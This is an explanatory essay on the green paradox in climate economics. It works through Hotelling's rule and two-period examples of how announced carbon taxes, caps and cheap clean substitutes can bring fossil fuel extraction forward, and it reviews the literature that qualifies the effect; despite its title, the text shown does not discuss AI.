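# The green paradox, and whether expected AI rules or defences could speed up AI development

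## What the green paradox claims, and the economics behind it

The green paradox is a claim in the economics of climate policy. It holds that owners of coal, oil and gas sell more of their fuel today if they expect a future restriction on fossil fuel or a cheap clean rival to it, so emissions rise in the meantime. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn, who headed the Ifo Institute for economic research in Munich, named the idea in the late 2000s. It is an example of what economists call an anticipation effect, in which people change what they do now because they expect a rule that is not yet in force.

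Suppose a man owns an oil field where each barrel costs $20 to extract and sells for $70 (the numbers are invented). The countries that buy his oil announce that in 20 years they will start taxing it at $80 a barrel. The barrels he planned to sell after that date immediately lose much of their value, so he has a reason to drill more wells and sell that oil before the tax starts. If enough owners do the same, the extra oil lowers the price, people burn more of it, and the announced tax raises emissions in the years before it takes effect.

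Whether he drills depends on a sum that he was already doing before anyone mentioned a tax.

### Oil in the ground as an asset

Unlike a carmaker, who can build another car after selling one, an oil owner who sells a barrel permanently has one barrel fewer. His field is therefore a store of wealth, and he has to decide how much to keep as oil and how much to sell. A barrel still underground is worth its market price minus the cost of extracting it. Economists call this difference the scarcity rent, and here it is $50. Competition would push the price of an ordinary product down towards its cost, but with oil the gap can persist because the owner wants compensation for giving up a barrel he could have sold later.

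If he sells a barrel now and puts the $50 in the bank at 5 percent, he has $52.50 in a year. If he waits, he gets next year's price minus $20. The two are equal when next year's price is $72.50, so he should wait if he expects a higher price and sell now if he expects a lower one.

Every other owner is doing this sum as well, and their decisions move the price. When they expect it to climb quickly they hold oil back, which raises today's price until waiting no longer pays better than selling. When they expect it to climb slowly they rush to sell, and today's price drops. The market settles where nobody gains by shifting a barrel from one year to another, which means that the scarcity rent grows each year by exactly the rate of interest. The American economist Harold Hotelling worked this out in 1931, and it is now the Hotelling rule. With *c* for the cost of extraction, λ for today's scarcity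 rent and *r* for the rate of interest, the price after *t* years is

p(t) = c + λ × (1 + r)^t

That gives 20 + 50 × 1.05 = 72.50 for next year and 20 + 50 × 2.65, or about 153, for year 20.

Now put the tax back in. Without it, a barrel sold in year 20 earns a rent of $133, which at 5 percent interest is worth $50 today, the same as selling at once. With the tax, and the market price still at $153, the owner keeps only $53, which is worth about $20 today. He will not wait 20 years for $20 when he can have $50 now, and so the old price path cannot survive the announcement. Owners move sales forward, the price sinks in the early years and rises in the later ones, and this goes on until all dates that still have sales are equally good again. (The shape of the tax over time matters a great deal here. A tax that took the same share of the rent in every year would leave the owner's comparison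 where it was.)

The formula above treats the cost of extraction as fixed. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008), which made the argument well known, lets the cost rise as the easy deposits run out. The yearly rise in price, divided by the scarcity rent, must then equal the rate of interest. The rent itself grows more slowly than the rate of interest, because rising costs offset part of the rise in price.

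Sinn's figures suggest that these rents are large for oil and gas but much smaller for coal. His 2008 paper put the average cost of producing crude oil at about 15 percent of the 2006 price. *The Green Paradox*, a newspaper essay (Sinn 2009), compared an oil price of a little over $60 with extraction costs of $1 to $1.50 in the Gulf and at most $15 in the Canadian tar sands. A magazine article with the same title (Sinn 2012) put oil and gas prices at about seven times the cost of finding and extracting them, and coal prices at a little more than twice. The low rent on coal weakens the argument, because the 2008 paper estimates that coal makes up about two thirds of the carbon in fossil reserves. Owners of the fuel that matters most for the climate therefore have the least to protect by selling early. Using average costs also makes the case look slightly stronger than it is, because an owner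 deciding when to sell considers the cost of his own next barrel.

A more basic doubt is whether fuel owners follow Hotelling's rule at all. Economists who went through Hotelling's papers concluded that he had not designed it for studying energy markets, according to *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics*. Oil prices do not clearly support the rule either. In an introductory comment for the Review of Environmental Economics and Policy (2015), Sinn observed that oil in April 2015 cost about as much in real terms as it had just before the price jump of May 1979. Stocks had shrunk and the world economy had grown in between, so the rule would predict a substantial rise. Sinn attributes the flat price to the green paradox itself, arguing that owners saw green policies coming and sold early, which kept prices low. But the price series alone cannot rule out another explanation,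 that owners simply do not plan decades ahead, in which case the mechanism behind the paradox is missing.

### The clean substitute

Instead of a tax, many of the models weaken the future market for oil with a clean substitute, meaning carbon-free energy that can replace fossil fuel in any amount at a given cost. Economists call this a backstop. It puts a ceiling on the price of oil, since nobody will pay more for oil than for the alternative. If the substitute costs the equivalent of $160 a barrel, the price in the example reaches the ceiling after about 21 years, and by then the owners must have sold everything they mean to sell. A cheaper substitute lowers the ceiling. This reduces the rent on the last barrel, and because rents at all earlier dates are tied to it through the rate of interest, the price today falls too.

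Sinn himself doubts that green energy can fully replace fossil fuel. In the Review of Environmental Economics and Policy, he argued that wind and solar power are too variable, and that Germany would have needed 3,500 pumped-storage plants to smooth its output of both in 2013, more than a hundred times what it had. He considered storing energy by pumping water or making methane, but did not discuss batteries. In his view, green energy subsidies somewhat lower demand for fossil fuel at every date but never impose a hard ceiling on its price. In his account the subsidies can still speed up extraction, because that depends on whether fossil fuel owners expect the damage to their revenues to grow.

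### From tax theory to "announced expropriation"

The pieces of the argument are much older than its name. Sinn came to it through the theory of taxation. Sinn (1982), *Taxation, Growth, and Resource Extraction*, first presented at a German economics conference in 1979, asked how taxes on sales, capital income and capital gains distort an economy in which some firms own a fixed stock of a resource. The paper also explains why Hotelling's condition is needed. If prices followed an arbitrary path, a resource firm would at any moment either extract as fast as it physically could or stop altogether. The firm is indifferent between extracting now and later only when the condition holds, and buyers' demand then determines how much it extracts.

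A second 1982 paper, in German, dealt with sales taxes on oil. Sinn later credited it with showing that a sales tax whose rate rises over time speeds up extraction if extraction costs nothing. Sinn and Ngo Van Long showed in *Surprise Price Shifts, Tax Changes and the Supply Behaviour* (1985) that an unexpected rise in today's price can make a resource firm extract more or less, depending on how it expects the price to change afterwards. In the 1990s others brought climate change into the analysis. Peter Sinclair pointed out in 1992 that an oil owner's main decision is when to extract, and concluded that a carbon tax should shrink over time relative to the owner's rent.

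In 2008, Sinn applied this reasoning to the climate policies governments were pursuing. The countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, were insulating homes, subsidising wind power and making cars lighter, and they were promising to do more each decade. All of these measures cut the demand for fuel. Sinn complained that nobody had asked how the suppliers would respond. He published a German book on the subject that year, and *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2012) is the revised English version.

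His best-known phrase for the mechanism comes from the 2009 essay, where he called a policy that grows greener over time an "announced expropriation". The 2008 paper considers an oil sheikh who fears that a rival will overthrow his family and take the field. If the chance of this is 3 percent a year, the sheikh discounts the future as if the interest rate were 8 percent instead of 5, and he will leave a barrel in the ground only if he expects its price to rise by about $4 in the coming year instead of $2.50. A tax that leaves him 3 percent less of his rent each year than the year before adds the same 3 percent to his discount rate. An owner who cares only about the average return would therefore respond to the tax as he would to the risk of a coup.

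Sinn cites a 2000 study by Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon that gives mixed evidence on whether owners who fear a coup pump oil faster. Countries with more political risk generally extracted their oil more slowly, because the same risk discourages companies from exploring and buying equipment. When Bohn and Deacon separated the kinds of risk, frequent coups and constitutional changes were associated with faster extraction, and dictators conserved more oil than democracies. Sinn reads this as full support for his view, arguing that democracy threatens the clans that own the oil. That reading is generous, because the study's main result goes against his view.

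### Weak and strong forms

Even if oil owners do sell early, the climate may not end up worse off, because some of the oil they would have sold later may stay in the ground. To account for this, Reyer Gerlagh, an economist at Tilburg University, split the claim into two forms in *Too Much Oil* (2010), a working paper published as a journal article in 2011. He defined them for the case of a cheaper clean substitute, and economists have since applied them to taxes and other policies.

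In the weak green paradox, emissions rise in the near term. In the strong green paradox, the total damage from emissions over all time also rises, with later damage discounted at the rate of interest.

If the stock of fuel is fixed and owners will eventually sell all of it, carbon emitted earlier warms the planet for longer. Gerlagh assumes that the damage from an extra tonne grows more slowly than the rate of interest, so an early tonne does more damage than a late one in present value. Under these assumptions, a cheaper substitute produces both forms of the paradox. A policy can produce the weak form without the strong one if it makes some deposits not worth extracting. Emissions might then rise for 15 years and still total less over the century. By Gerlagh's estimates, this is the case that matters, because coal reserves alone hold between 500 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, while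 emissions from 2010 onwards would have to stay well below 500 billion tonnes to keep warming under 2 degrees. In his models, the strong form weakens once extraction costs rise with depletion, and both forms may vanish if the substitute is imperfect.

Even the strong form concerns only climate damage, not overall welfare. Gerlagh deliberately leaves out the gains to users from cheaper energy.

The distinction has not settled the argument, because people disagree about how to weigh early damage against late damage. Van der Ploeg (2016) argues in *Potential Counterproductivity of Second-Best Climate Policies* that postponed carbon taxes and renewable subsidies do eventually leave more fuel in the ground. In his view, this long-run gain outweighs the early damage if demand for fuel responds little to price, supply responds strongly, and society discounts future climate damage only lightly. Sinn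 distrusts any standard that counts only the total carbon burned. He argues that if we gave no weight to time, the best rate of extraction would be zero even without global warming, so timing must count for something. He has a point about this extreme case, but one can care a lot about the total and still give timing some weight.

### Leakage and rebound

Two other ways in which a climate policy can disappoint look much like the green paradox.

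Carbon leakage moves emissions between countries. If Europe taxes carbon, Europeans buy less oil, the world price drops, and drivers elsewhere buy more. Factories that use a lot of energy may also move to where carbon is untaxed. Leakage happens while the policy is in force and doesn't require anyone to look ahead. Van der Ploeg describes the green paradox as the same effect across time instead of space, because in both cases fuel that one group of buyers gives up goes to another group at a lower price. The two effects can add up, as in Sinn's example of a group of countries that caps its emissions and tightens the cap quickly over the years. The rest of the world burns the fuel that these countries no longer buy, plus the fuel that owners are hurrying to sell before the cap tightens further. For a while, leakage would then exceed 100 percent, meaning that the other countries would add more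 carbon than the capped ones cut.

A rebound comes after a restriction ends. If a government bans drilling for five years and then lifts the ban, companies will work through the projects they had put off, and output may run above normal for some time, but the ban did hold emissions down while it lasted. (Energy economists also use "rebound" for the extra driving people do when cars become cheaper to run, which is a different effect.) To find a green paradox in the data, one therefore has to look at the period between when people learn of a rule and when it takes effect.

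## How an expected tax, cap or cheap substitute brings extraction forward

A market with only two periods is enough to show how an expected policy brings sales forward. Many small owners hold 100 units of oil between them, and extracting it costs them nothing. In each period the price is 100 minus the quantity they sell, so 70 units would fetch 30 each. Money in the bank earns 50 percent between the two periods, which at 5 percent a year puts them a little over eight years apart. (The numbers are again invented.)

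Under the Hotelling rule, the price in period two must be 1.5 times the price in period one. Let the owners sell *q* units in period one. They sell the other 100 − q in period two, since nobody gains by leaving free oil in the ground. The price is then 100 − q in period one and 100 − (100 − q), which is just q, in period two. The rule becomes

q = 1.5 × (100 − q)

and the solution is q = 60. Owners sell 60 units at a price of 40, and later 40 units at a price of 60.

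### A tax that starts in period two

Now the government announces that it will tax oil at 15 a unit from period two. If the owners kept to their plan, they would receive 45 for a unit in period two instead of 60. That is worth 30 in period one, when a unit sells for 40, so they start moving oil forward. Each unit they move lowers the early price and raises the later one, and they stop when the two are equally good again:

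q − 15 = 1.5 × (100 − q)

This gives q = 66, which leaves 34 units for period two. The early price is 34. Buyers in period two pay 66, and the owners keep 51 after tax, which is 1.5 times 34. The tax raises emissions by a tenth before it starts, but it doesn't reduce the total because the owners still sell all 100 units.

The expected tax makes all of the owners' oil worth less to them, including the oil they sell before the tax exists. In period one, every unit is worth 34 to them instead of 40. People who buy oil in period one pay less than they would have without any climate policy.

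An uncertain tax also brings extraction forward. An owner who cares only about his average return treats a 50% chance of a 15 tax as a certain tax of 7.5, and the split becomes 63 and 37. If the legislature then votes the tax down, the owners will already have sold three extra units in anticipation of it.

### Taxes that take a share of the owner's income

Sinn's 2008 analysis begins with a tax on cash flow, which is the owner's revenue minus extraction costs. If the government takes 25 percent in both periods, owners following their untaxed plan would keep 30 of the early price of 40 and 45 of the later price of 60. The later amount is still 1.5 times the earlier one, so they have no reason to shift extraction between periods. The tax makes owners a quarter poorer but doesn't change how fast they extract the oil. Sinn compares this to a set of pistons joined by pipes, where pushing one down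 makes the others rise but pushing equally on all of them moves none.

If the 25 percent tax applies only in period two, the condition is

0.75 × q = 1.5 × (100 − q)

and the owners sell 66.7 units and then 33.3. Dividing both sides by 0.75 turns this into q = 2 × (100 − q), which is the condition for an untaxed market where the interest rate is 100 percent instead of 50. This is why a rising tax on cash flow works like a higher discount rate, the return an owner demands for waiting.

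Sinn's sheikh, who fears a coup, is in the same position. If there is a one-in-four chance that a rival seizes the oil between the periods, he expects on average to collect 75 percent of the later price, so by the same equation he sells 66.7 units in the first period. If he faces both the tax and the rival, he sells 72.7.

With many years instead of two periods, Sinn's condition is

i + π − θ̂ = (yearly rise in price) ÷ (price − cost of extraction)

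Here *i* is the interest rate, π is the yearly chance of losing the field, and θ̂ is the yearly growth rate of the share of cash flow the owner keeps after tax. This growth rate is negative when the tax is rising. The risk of losing the field and the rising tax both add to the discount rate, so at 5 percent interest, a sheikh who faces a 3 percent yearly risk of a coup and a tax that shrinks his share of cash flow by 3 percent a year will discount the future at 11 percent.

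Sinn adds that a coup would be a loss to the oil's owner but not to society, because the oil would still exist. In his account, owners who fear a coup therefore extract too fast even before any government takes up climate policy, and they also ignore the warming that their fuel causes. A tax that everyone expects to rise speeds up extraction further.

### The tax that changes nothing

Most proposals for a carbon tax charge a fixed sum per tonne and raise it over time. Take a tax of 10 a unit in period one and 15 in period two. The condition is

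q − 15 = 1.5 × (100 − q − 10)

and q comes out at 60, the same as with no tax. Although the tax rises by half, nothing moves, because a payment of 15 in period two costs the owner exactly 10 in period one's money. Whenever he sells a unit, the tax on it costs him 10. All the owners together owe 1,000 on oil that was worth 4,000, and no change in their timing makes that bill smaller. (It is the 25 percent tax again, since 10 is a quarter of 40 and 15 is a quarter of 60.) Van der Werf and Di Maria (2011), in *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy*, derive the same result for a market with many years: a tax that grows at the rate of interest works as a lump sum on the whole stock, as long as owners still sell all of it.

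If the tax stays at 10 in both periods, the condition is

q − 10 = 1.5 × (100 − q − 10)

which gives sales of 58 and 42. The later payment costs only 6.67 in period one's money, so an owner saves 3.33 on every unit he holds back. A constant tax per unit slows extraction down.

The three taxes fit one formula:

q = 60 + 0.6 × (present value of the second tax − first tax)

For the tax that starts late, the bracket is 10 − 0, which gives 66. For the taxes of 10 and 15 it is zero, and for the constant tax it is 6.67 − 10, which gives 58. Sinn and Long proved in 1985 that, in general, a tax per unit does not change when owners sell if it grows at their discount rate. If it grows faster they sell earlier, and if it grows more slowly they sell later. The level of the tax does not affect the timing unless it is so high that some oil stays in the ground. Sinn's later work on climate policy builds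 on this result.

In 2015 Sinn applied the rule to any policy that weakens the future market for fuel. His "price wedge" is the amount by which the policy would lower the price owners receive if they kept to their old sales plan. Owners sell earlier if the present value of the wedge grows over time. Sinn compares them to a farmer who harvests in light rain because he expects a storm. Suppose that no government taxes oil, but insulation and lighter cars lower what buyers will pay by 10 in period one and by 20 in period two. The second wedge is worth 13.3 in period one's money, more than the first, so the owners sell 62 units early and 38 late. Buyers need less oil in period one than before, but they burn two more units because the owners now accept 28 a unit instead of 40.

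When extraction costs something, a constant tax on the sale price delays some of it. The owner cannot deduct his costs, so the tax acts partly as a rise in costs, and he extracts later in order to pay it later. The effect is small when costs are small. Sinn shows that a sales tax is neutral if its rate grows each year by the discount rate times the share of costs in the price. With a discount rate of 5 percent and costs at 15 percent of the price, Sinn's figure for crude oil in 2006, the tax rate would have to grow by 0.75 percent a year. A tax that climbed steadily from 20 to 22 percent of the price over ten years would grow faster than that and bring extraction forward, as would almost any sales tax that people expect to become stricter.

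### Whether real carbon taxes rise that fast

In *When Do Increasing Carbon Taxes Accelerate Global Warming?*, Edenhofer and Kalkuhl (2011) added a per-unit tax that grows at a constant rate forever to Sinn's model, and found much less cause for concern. The tax clearly makes warming worse only if it starts below a certain threshold and also grows faster than the resource owners' discount rate.

The threshold is the tax that takes the owners' entire rent. In the two-period market, that is a tax of 40 and then 60, the whole price in each period. Under a higher tax, buyers would not want all 100 units even if the owners gave the oil away, so some of it stays in the ground. Above the threshold, a steeply rising tax can bring some extraction forward while reducing the total. A tax of 36 that doubles to 72 leads to sales of 64 and 28, so buyers burn four more units in period one than they would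 without the tax, but eight units are never extracted.

Edenhofer and Kalkuhl looked at the carbon taxes that six climate-economy models had calculated for various limits on warming. In William Nordhaus's DICE model, the taxes grew by at most 3.3 percent a year, while capital earned 5.5 percent. In POLES the figures were 3.7 and 8 percent. MERGE was the only model in which the tax's growth rate exceeded the interest rate, at 5.8 percent against 5. Real oil owners probably use higher discount rates than those in any of these models. Edenhofer and Kalkuhl cite a 1986 estimate by the oil economist Morris Adelman, who put the discount rates of OPEC countries above 25 percent, partly because their economies depend so much on oil, and they give about 10 percent for industrial countries. The higher the owners' discount rate, the faster a tax must rise before it brings extraction forward. An owner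 who fears a coup discounts future income heavily, so he pumps quickly anyway and a rising tax is less likely to make him pump faster.

The starting levels of the taxes are less reassuring. Edenhofer and Kalkuhl report an argument by the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel that a tax of $656 per tonne of carbon would certainly cut emissions from the first day, and that one above $367 probably would. The taxes in the six models started at between $5 and $376, in 2005 dollars. Nearly all of them were below both thresholds, so confidence that they would not raise early emissions depends almost entirely on how slowly they grow.

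Edenhofer and Kalkuhl's comparison also assumes that each tax starts immediately at a positive level and that the government keeps to the path for good. Owners more often expect a policy that does not exist yet. A tax that is zero this year and 15 later grows faster than any discount rate, and this is the case that gave sales of 66 and 34. Such delays are common. The Kyoto Protocol dates from 1997, came into force in 2005 and set its first limits for the period from 2008, and van der Werf and Di Maria count these implementation lags as a separate route to the green paradox. Edenhofer and Kalkuhl are right that a well-designed tax carries little risk, but their comparison does not show what happens when a government has only promised a tax.

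Even when a tax starts today, owners have to guess what the next one will be. Hoel studied this in a model, described by van der Werf and Di Maria, where the government cannot bind its successors and owners take the present tax as a sign of the future one. Suppose a government introduces a tax of 10 and says nothing about period two. If owners expect another 10, they sell 58 units now, and if they expect 15, they sell 60. If they expect 20, they sell 62, which is more than if the government had done nothing. Sinn thinks real governments will always face the last case, because voters will demand stricter policy as the world warms and no parliament can bind later ones. His political forecast may be right, but it doesn't come from the model, which takes the taxes owners expect as given and calculates their sales.

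### A cheap substitute

A substitute can lower the later price of oil without any tax. Suppose that unlimited clean energy will be available in period two at 55 for the equivalent of a unit of oil. Oil would otherwise have sold for 60, so the substitute caps its price at 55. Under the Hotelling rule, the price in period one must then be 55 ÷ 1.5, or 36.7. At that price buyers want 63.3 units, which leaves 36.7 units for period two. Buyers in period two want 45 units of energy at a price of 55, and the substitute supplies the missing 8.3.

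| Policy | Units sold, period one | Units sold, period two | Price to buyers | Price owners keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40, then 60 | 40, then 60 |
| Tax of 15 in period two | 66 | 34 | 34, then 66 | 34, then 51 |
| Tax of 10, then 15 | 60 | 40 | 40, then 60 | 30, then 45 |
| Tax of 10 in both periods | 58 | 42 | 42, then 58 | 32, then 48 |
| Substitute at 55 in period two | 63.3 | 36.7 | 36.7, then 55 | 36.7, then 55 |

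A cheaper substitute increases extraction in period one. If the substitute costs 30, the early price falls to 20 and owners sell 80 of their 100 units before it arrives. A subsidy that lowers the substitute's price to 30 has the same effect.

The substitute at 55 lowers the later price by only 5 but moves 3.3 units of extraction forward, while a tax of 5 in period two would move only 2. Under a tax, each unit that owners shift out of period two makes the remaining units scarcer and raises their price, which offsets part of the tax. The substitute removes this offset because it holds the price at 55 however little oil is left. A substitute therefore brings more extraction forward than a tax that would cause the same loss under the old plan.

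In a model with many years instead of two periods, oil is cheaper in every year up to the switch. Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, point out that the old and new price paths can never meet, because two paths that obey the Hotelling rule and meet once are the same path, and these two must end at different ceilings. Buyers therefore use more oil every year. The total stock is unchanged, so it runs out sooner and the world switches to clean energy earlier.

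This depends on the substitute being too expensive to keep any oil off the market permanently, which holds here because the oil costs nothing to extract. Sinn doubts that such a substitute is coming, but points out that the possibility of one, such as nuclear fusion, works through expectations in the same way. If owners in the two-period market think there is a 50% chance that the substitute will be available at a price of 55, they sell 61.3 units in the first period.

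### A cap that starts decades from now

In this example, a cap on the quantity sold can have the same effect as the tax of 15. If the government announces that it will allow only 34 units in period two, the owners have to sell the other 66 in period one, and permits to use oil under the cap will trade at 15.

With two periods, everything that the cap forbids has to move forward. A real cap can also push oil to the far side of the restriction, after the limit has stopped mattering. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, work this out for a case with a simple formula. Extraction is free, as above. Demand is α ÷ p^η, where α is a constant and η is the price elasticity, so that a 1 percent rise in price cuts consumption by about η percent. With an interest rate of δ, the Hotelling rule makes the price grow at the rate δ, and consumption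 then shrinks at the rate δ times η. All the oil has to be sold in the end. A quantity that starts at q₀ and shrinks at a steady rate δη adds up to q₀ ÷ δη over all time, and setting this equal to the stock S gives q₀ = δηS. Consumption after *t* years is

q(t) = δηS e^(−δηt)

Norman and Schlenker set δ at 0.03 and η at 0.59, in line with other economists' estimates for oil. The product is 0.0177, so owners sell about 1.8 percent of the original stock in the first year. Annual sales then fall by about 1.8 percent a year, halving every 39 years.

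The cap comes from the Waxman-Markey bill, which Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never made law. The bill called for cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the United States by 83 percent by 2050. The example applies this cut to all oil consumption, so from 2050 people may use only 17 percent of the 2010 amount. Without the cap, consumption would have fallen to 49 percent of its 2010 level by 2050, so the cap binds. It stops binding when scarcity alone would have brought consumption down to 17 percent. This happens when e^(−0.0177t) = 0.17, which gives t = ln(1 ÷ 0.17) ÷ 0.0177 = 1.77 ÷ 0.0177 = 100 years, or the year 2110. From then on, oil would be so expensive that people would use less than the cap allows.

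Between 2050 and 2110 the cap blocks the sale of about 14 percent of the whole oil stock. The owners still intend to sell that oil, so they shift it to years when the cap does not bind, with roughly three quarters going to the years before 2050 and the rest to the years after 2110. Because they have more left to sell after 2110, consumption stays at the limit for longer, and Norman and Schlenker calculate that the cap's effect ends in 2122 instead of 2110. The formulas imply that in the early years people burn about a fifth more oil than they would without the cap.

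That last figure comes from an example that Norman and Schlenker offer as an illustration, not a forecast. They estimate from market prices that the bill would have raised world oil use by 2 percent. The example has one worldwide cap, no growth in population or income, and no new oil discoveries. It is also very sensitive to the discount rate, which is 3 percent. At 10 percent, the rate Edenhofer and Kalkuhl give for owners in industrial countries, consumption would fall to 17 percent of its starting level by 2040 even without the law. The cap would then come ten years too late to restrict anybody, so nobody would sell oil earlier because of it. The same is true at any discount rate above about 7.5 percent. Growing demand for oil would have the opposite effect, because the cap would then restrict consumption more and for longer.

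### The assumptions that carry the result

All of these examples assume that owners eventually sell every unit, whatever the policy. Otherwise, owners could leave a unit in the ground, rather than extract it earlier, when they expect that selling it later will be unprofitable. In Sinn's model, the price of fuel rises without limit as the stock runs out while extraction costs stay bounded, so every deposit eventually becomes worth extracting. He defended the assumption by pointing to uses that have no obvious replacement, and doubted that helicopters and fighter planes would ever fly on hydrogen. The model needs only a little demand of this kind. *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy* (Österle, 2012) traced Sinn's result to the assumptions that the stock of fuel is fixed and no clean substitute exists. It found that if owners have to spend money looking for new deposits, even a rising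 tax on cash flow can slow warming, provided the tax starts high and its growth stays within a certain range.

The owners must also be able to pump faster. In the two-period market they move six units at no cost. A real owner has to drill more wells first, and Norman and Schlenker note that closing a running well is also expensive.

The model also assumes that each owner is too small to affect the price. A single owner of all 100 units would sell 50 in each period, because selling more than that in one period lowers his income. If he expected the tax of 15, he would still sell 50 in period one and would cut his period-two sales to 42.5, so the tax would bring no oil forward. This result depends on his having exactly enough oil to sell 50 units twice. With 80 units, he would bring three forward, while competing owners would bring six forward. The OPEC countries fall somewhere between a single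 seller and many small ones, so the competitive model probably overstates how much extraction they would bring forward.

The buyers in these examples respond only to today's price, while the owners plan for both periods. In practice, a household that expects expensive oil may buy a heat pump now and need less oil in both periods. If such purchases lower what buyers will pay by 10 in each period, the tax of 15 leads to early sales of 64 units instead of 66. With these numbers, foresight among buyers makes the increase in early extraction smaller but does not eliminate it. Van der Werf and Di Maria describe another of Hoel's models, in which clean energy needs investment in advance and pays back part of it immediately. In that model, a higher expected tax can lower extraction in the first period if the remaining fuel is cheap to extract.

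## What works against it: costly deposits and cancelled investment

In the two-period market, all 100 units of oil cost nothing to extract, so owners sell every unit under all but the harshest taxes. In reality, some oil costs nearly as much to extract as it sells for, and if a tax removes that margin, the owner leaves the oil in the ground.

### Deposits that a tax can shut out

Suppose that only 80 units of oil cost nothing to extract, and that further oil is plentiful but costs 60 a unit. The price is still 100 minus the quantity sold, and money still earns 50 percent between the periods.

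In period two the price reaches 60, where the costly oil becomes worth extracting, and there is so much of it that the price can't go higher. By the Hotelling rule, the price in period one must then be 60 ÷ 1.5, or 40. Nobody extracts the costly oil at that price, and buyers take 60 free units. This leaves 20 free units for period two, when buyers want 40, and the costly deposits supply the other 20. Sales are 60 and 40, as they were when all the oil was free.

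Now the government announces a tax of 15 a unit for period two. Owners of costly oil still need 60 a unit after tax, so buyers pay 75 and want only 25 units. Owners of free oil also keep 60 a unit, as they did without the tax, so they have no reason to sell sooner. Sales stay at 60 units in period one and fall to 25 in period two. The costly deposits supply 5 units instead of 20, and total sales fall from 100 to 85.

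With a tax of 30, the costly oil would have to sell at 90, where buyers want only 10 units. More free oil than that is left over from period one, so nobody extracts the costly oil and the owners of the 80 free units face the tax alone. If they sell *q* units early and 80 − q late, the later price is 100 − (80 − q), or 20 + q, and the condition is

20 + q − 30 = 1.5 × (100 − q)

Sales are then 64 units in period one and 16 in period two. Owners sell four more units in period one than they would have without a tax, but total sales fall from 100 to 80.

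| Policy in period two | Units sold, period one | Units sold, period two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Tax of 15 | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Tax of 20 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Tax of 30 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Tax of 70 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Substitute at 55 | 63.3 | 16.7 | 80 |

Up to a tax of 20, each extra unit of tax keeps one unit of costly oil in the ground and does not change early sales. Above 20, all the costly oil already stays in the ground, so a higher tax only causes free oil to be sold earlier, as in the original example.

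The tax of 30 produces Gerlagh's weak green paradox, since early emissions rise. Whether it produces the strong one depends on how much a late unit counts against an early one. Suppose each unit does the same damage in the period when people burn it. At 50 percent interest, a late unit then counts for two thirds of an early one. Total damage is 86.7 without the tax and 74.7 with it, a fall of 14 percent. The strong paradox would appear only if a late unit counted for less than a sixth of an early one, because the tax adds four early units and removes 24 late ones. (By the same measure the tax of 20 does a little better than the tax of 30, at 73.3.)

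Van der Ploeg and Withagen make this case with extraction costs that rise gradually as the good deposits run out. Without a carbon price, owners stop when extracting the next barrel would cost more than the clean substitute, so a cheaper substitute makes them stop sooner. In the example, a substitute at 55 undercuts the costly oil, which therefore stays in the ground. Owners of the oil that is free to extract still sell 63.3 units early, as they did when all 100 units were free, but they have only 16.7 left for later instead of 36.7.

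They also say the argument fails if owners would exhaust the oil anyway, as in Sinn's model. A slightly cheaper substitute then only makes them extract it sooner. Climate damage rises, although people as a whole may still gain because clean energy costs less.

Fossil fuels as a whole are unlikely to be fully exhausted, because coal holds most of the carbon and is more like the costly oil in the example than the free oil. Van der Ploeg and Withagen treat coal as a dirty backstop, abundant and available at a constant cost. In their simulations, a tax on coal was much better for the climate and overall welfare than a subsidy for renewables. The tax made the world use its oil for longer and delayed the switch to coal, which emits more carbon for the same energy.

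Another measure is the share of the later cut in sales that reappears as extra early sales. When all the oil was free to extract, the share was 100 percent. With the costly deposits and a tax of 30, it is 4 units out of 24, or 17 percent. Van der Ploeg and Withagen report much lower figures from Thomas Michielsen, who put published estimates of how buyers respond to fuel prices into a two-period model of oil and coal. The share was less than 3 percent for an expected carbon tax, about 5 percent for cheaper renewable electricity and 7 to 8 percent for cheaper bioenergy. These figures are low partly because some buyers use the cheap early oil in place of coal, so total emissions rise by less than oil emissions do.

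Carolyn Fischer and Stephen Salant, whose work van der Ploeg and Withagen also review, modelled five categories of oil with different costs and carbon contents. Every policy they tried made some emissions happen earlier, but the share shrank as the policy became stricter. In the two-period example the share grows with strictness instead, because there is only one category of costly oil and a tax of 20 already shuts all of it out. With five categories, a stricter policy usually shuts out another one.

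A weak paradox could still be harmful. Ralph Winter, also in van der Ploeg and Withagen's review, warned that extra near-term emissions might set off irreversible processes, such as the release of methane from the ocean floor. If that happened, leaving more oil in the ground later would not make up for it.

### Wells that cannot be hurried

An owner who wants to sell oil earlier has to extract it faster, and his existing wells give him little scope to do that. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling Under Pressure*, found that output from existing wells in Texas did not respond to the price of oil between 1990 and 2007. Underground pressure limits how fast oil can flow up a well, and the pressure falls as the oil leaves. A PBS summary describes a flow that starts high and declines rapidly. An operator gains little by holding oil back to wait for a better price, because he can recover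 that oil only gradually afterwards.

Drilling does respond to price. In Texas, a 10 percent higher price brought roughly 6 percent more drilling. It also raised the cost of drilling, as one would expect when many companies want rigs at the same time.

Anderson and colleagues therefore rebuilt Hotelling's theory around the decision to drill. The owner chooses when to drill, and the well then produces what its pressure allows. The revenue from a new well minus the cost of drilling it has to grow at the rate of interest, instead of the rent on a single barrel. The revised theory also fits the history of oil regions better. According to a summary from the University of Maryland, where Salant is a research professor, drilling declines over time at a steady price, while production first climbs to a peak and then falls.

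A green paradox rush therefore has to come from new wells, which cost more to drill when every owner wants them at once.

### Why an expected tax can cancel projects

New wells and mines also have to earn back what they cost, and some take much longer than others. Suppose an offshore platform costs $100 million and then earns $12 million a year for 20 years (invented numbers). At 5 percent interest, those earnings are worth about $150 million today, so the company would build it. But if the government announces a tax that will start in five years and cut the earnings to $4 million a year, the total is worth only about $84 million today. That is less than the platform costs, so the company cancels it. The oil it would have sold in the five untaxed years stays in the ground, so the announcement lowers emissions before the tax starts.

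A set of onshore wells for the same $100 million might earn 60, 35, 20, 10 and 5 million in its first five years and then run dry. Those earnings are worth about $118 million today, whether or not a tax comes in afterwards. A company that had planned to drill the wells in six years therefore has a good reason to drill them now.

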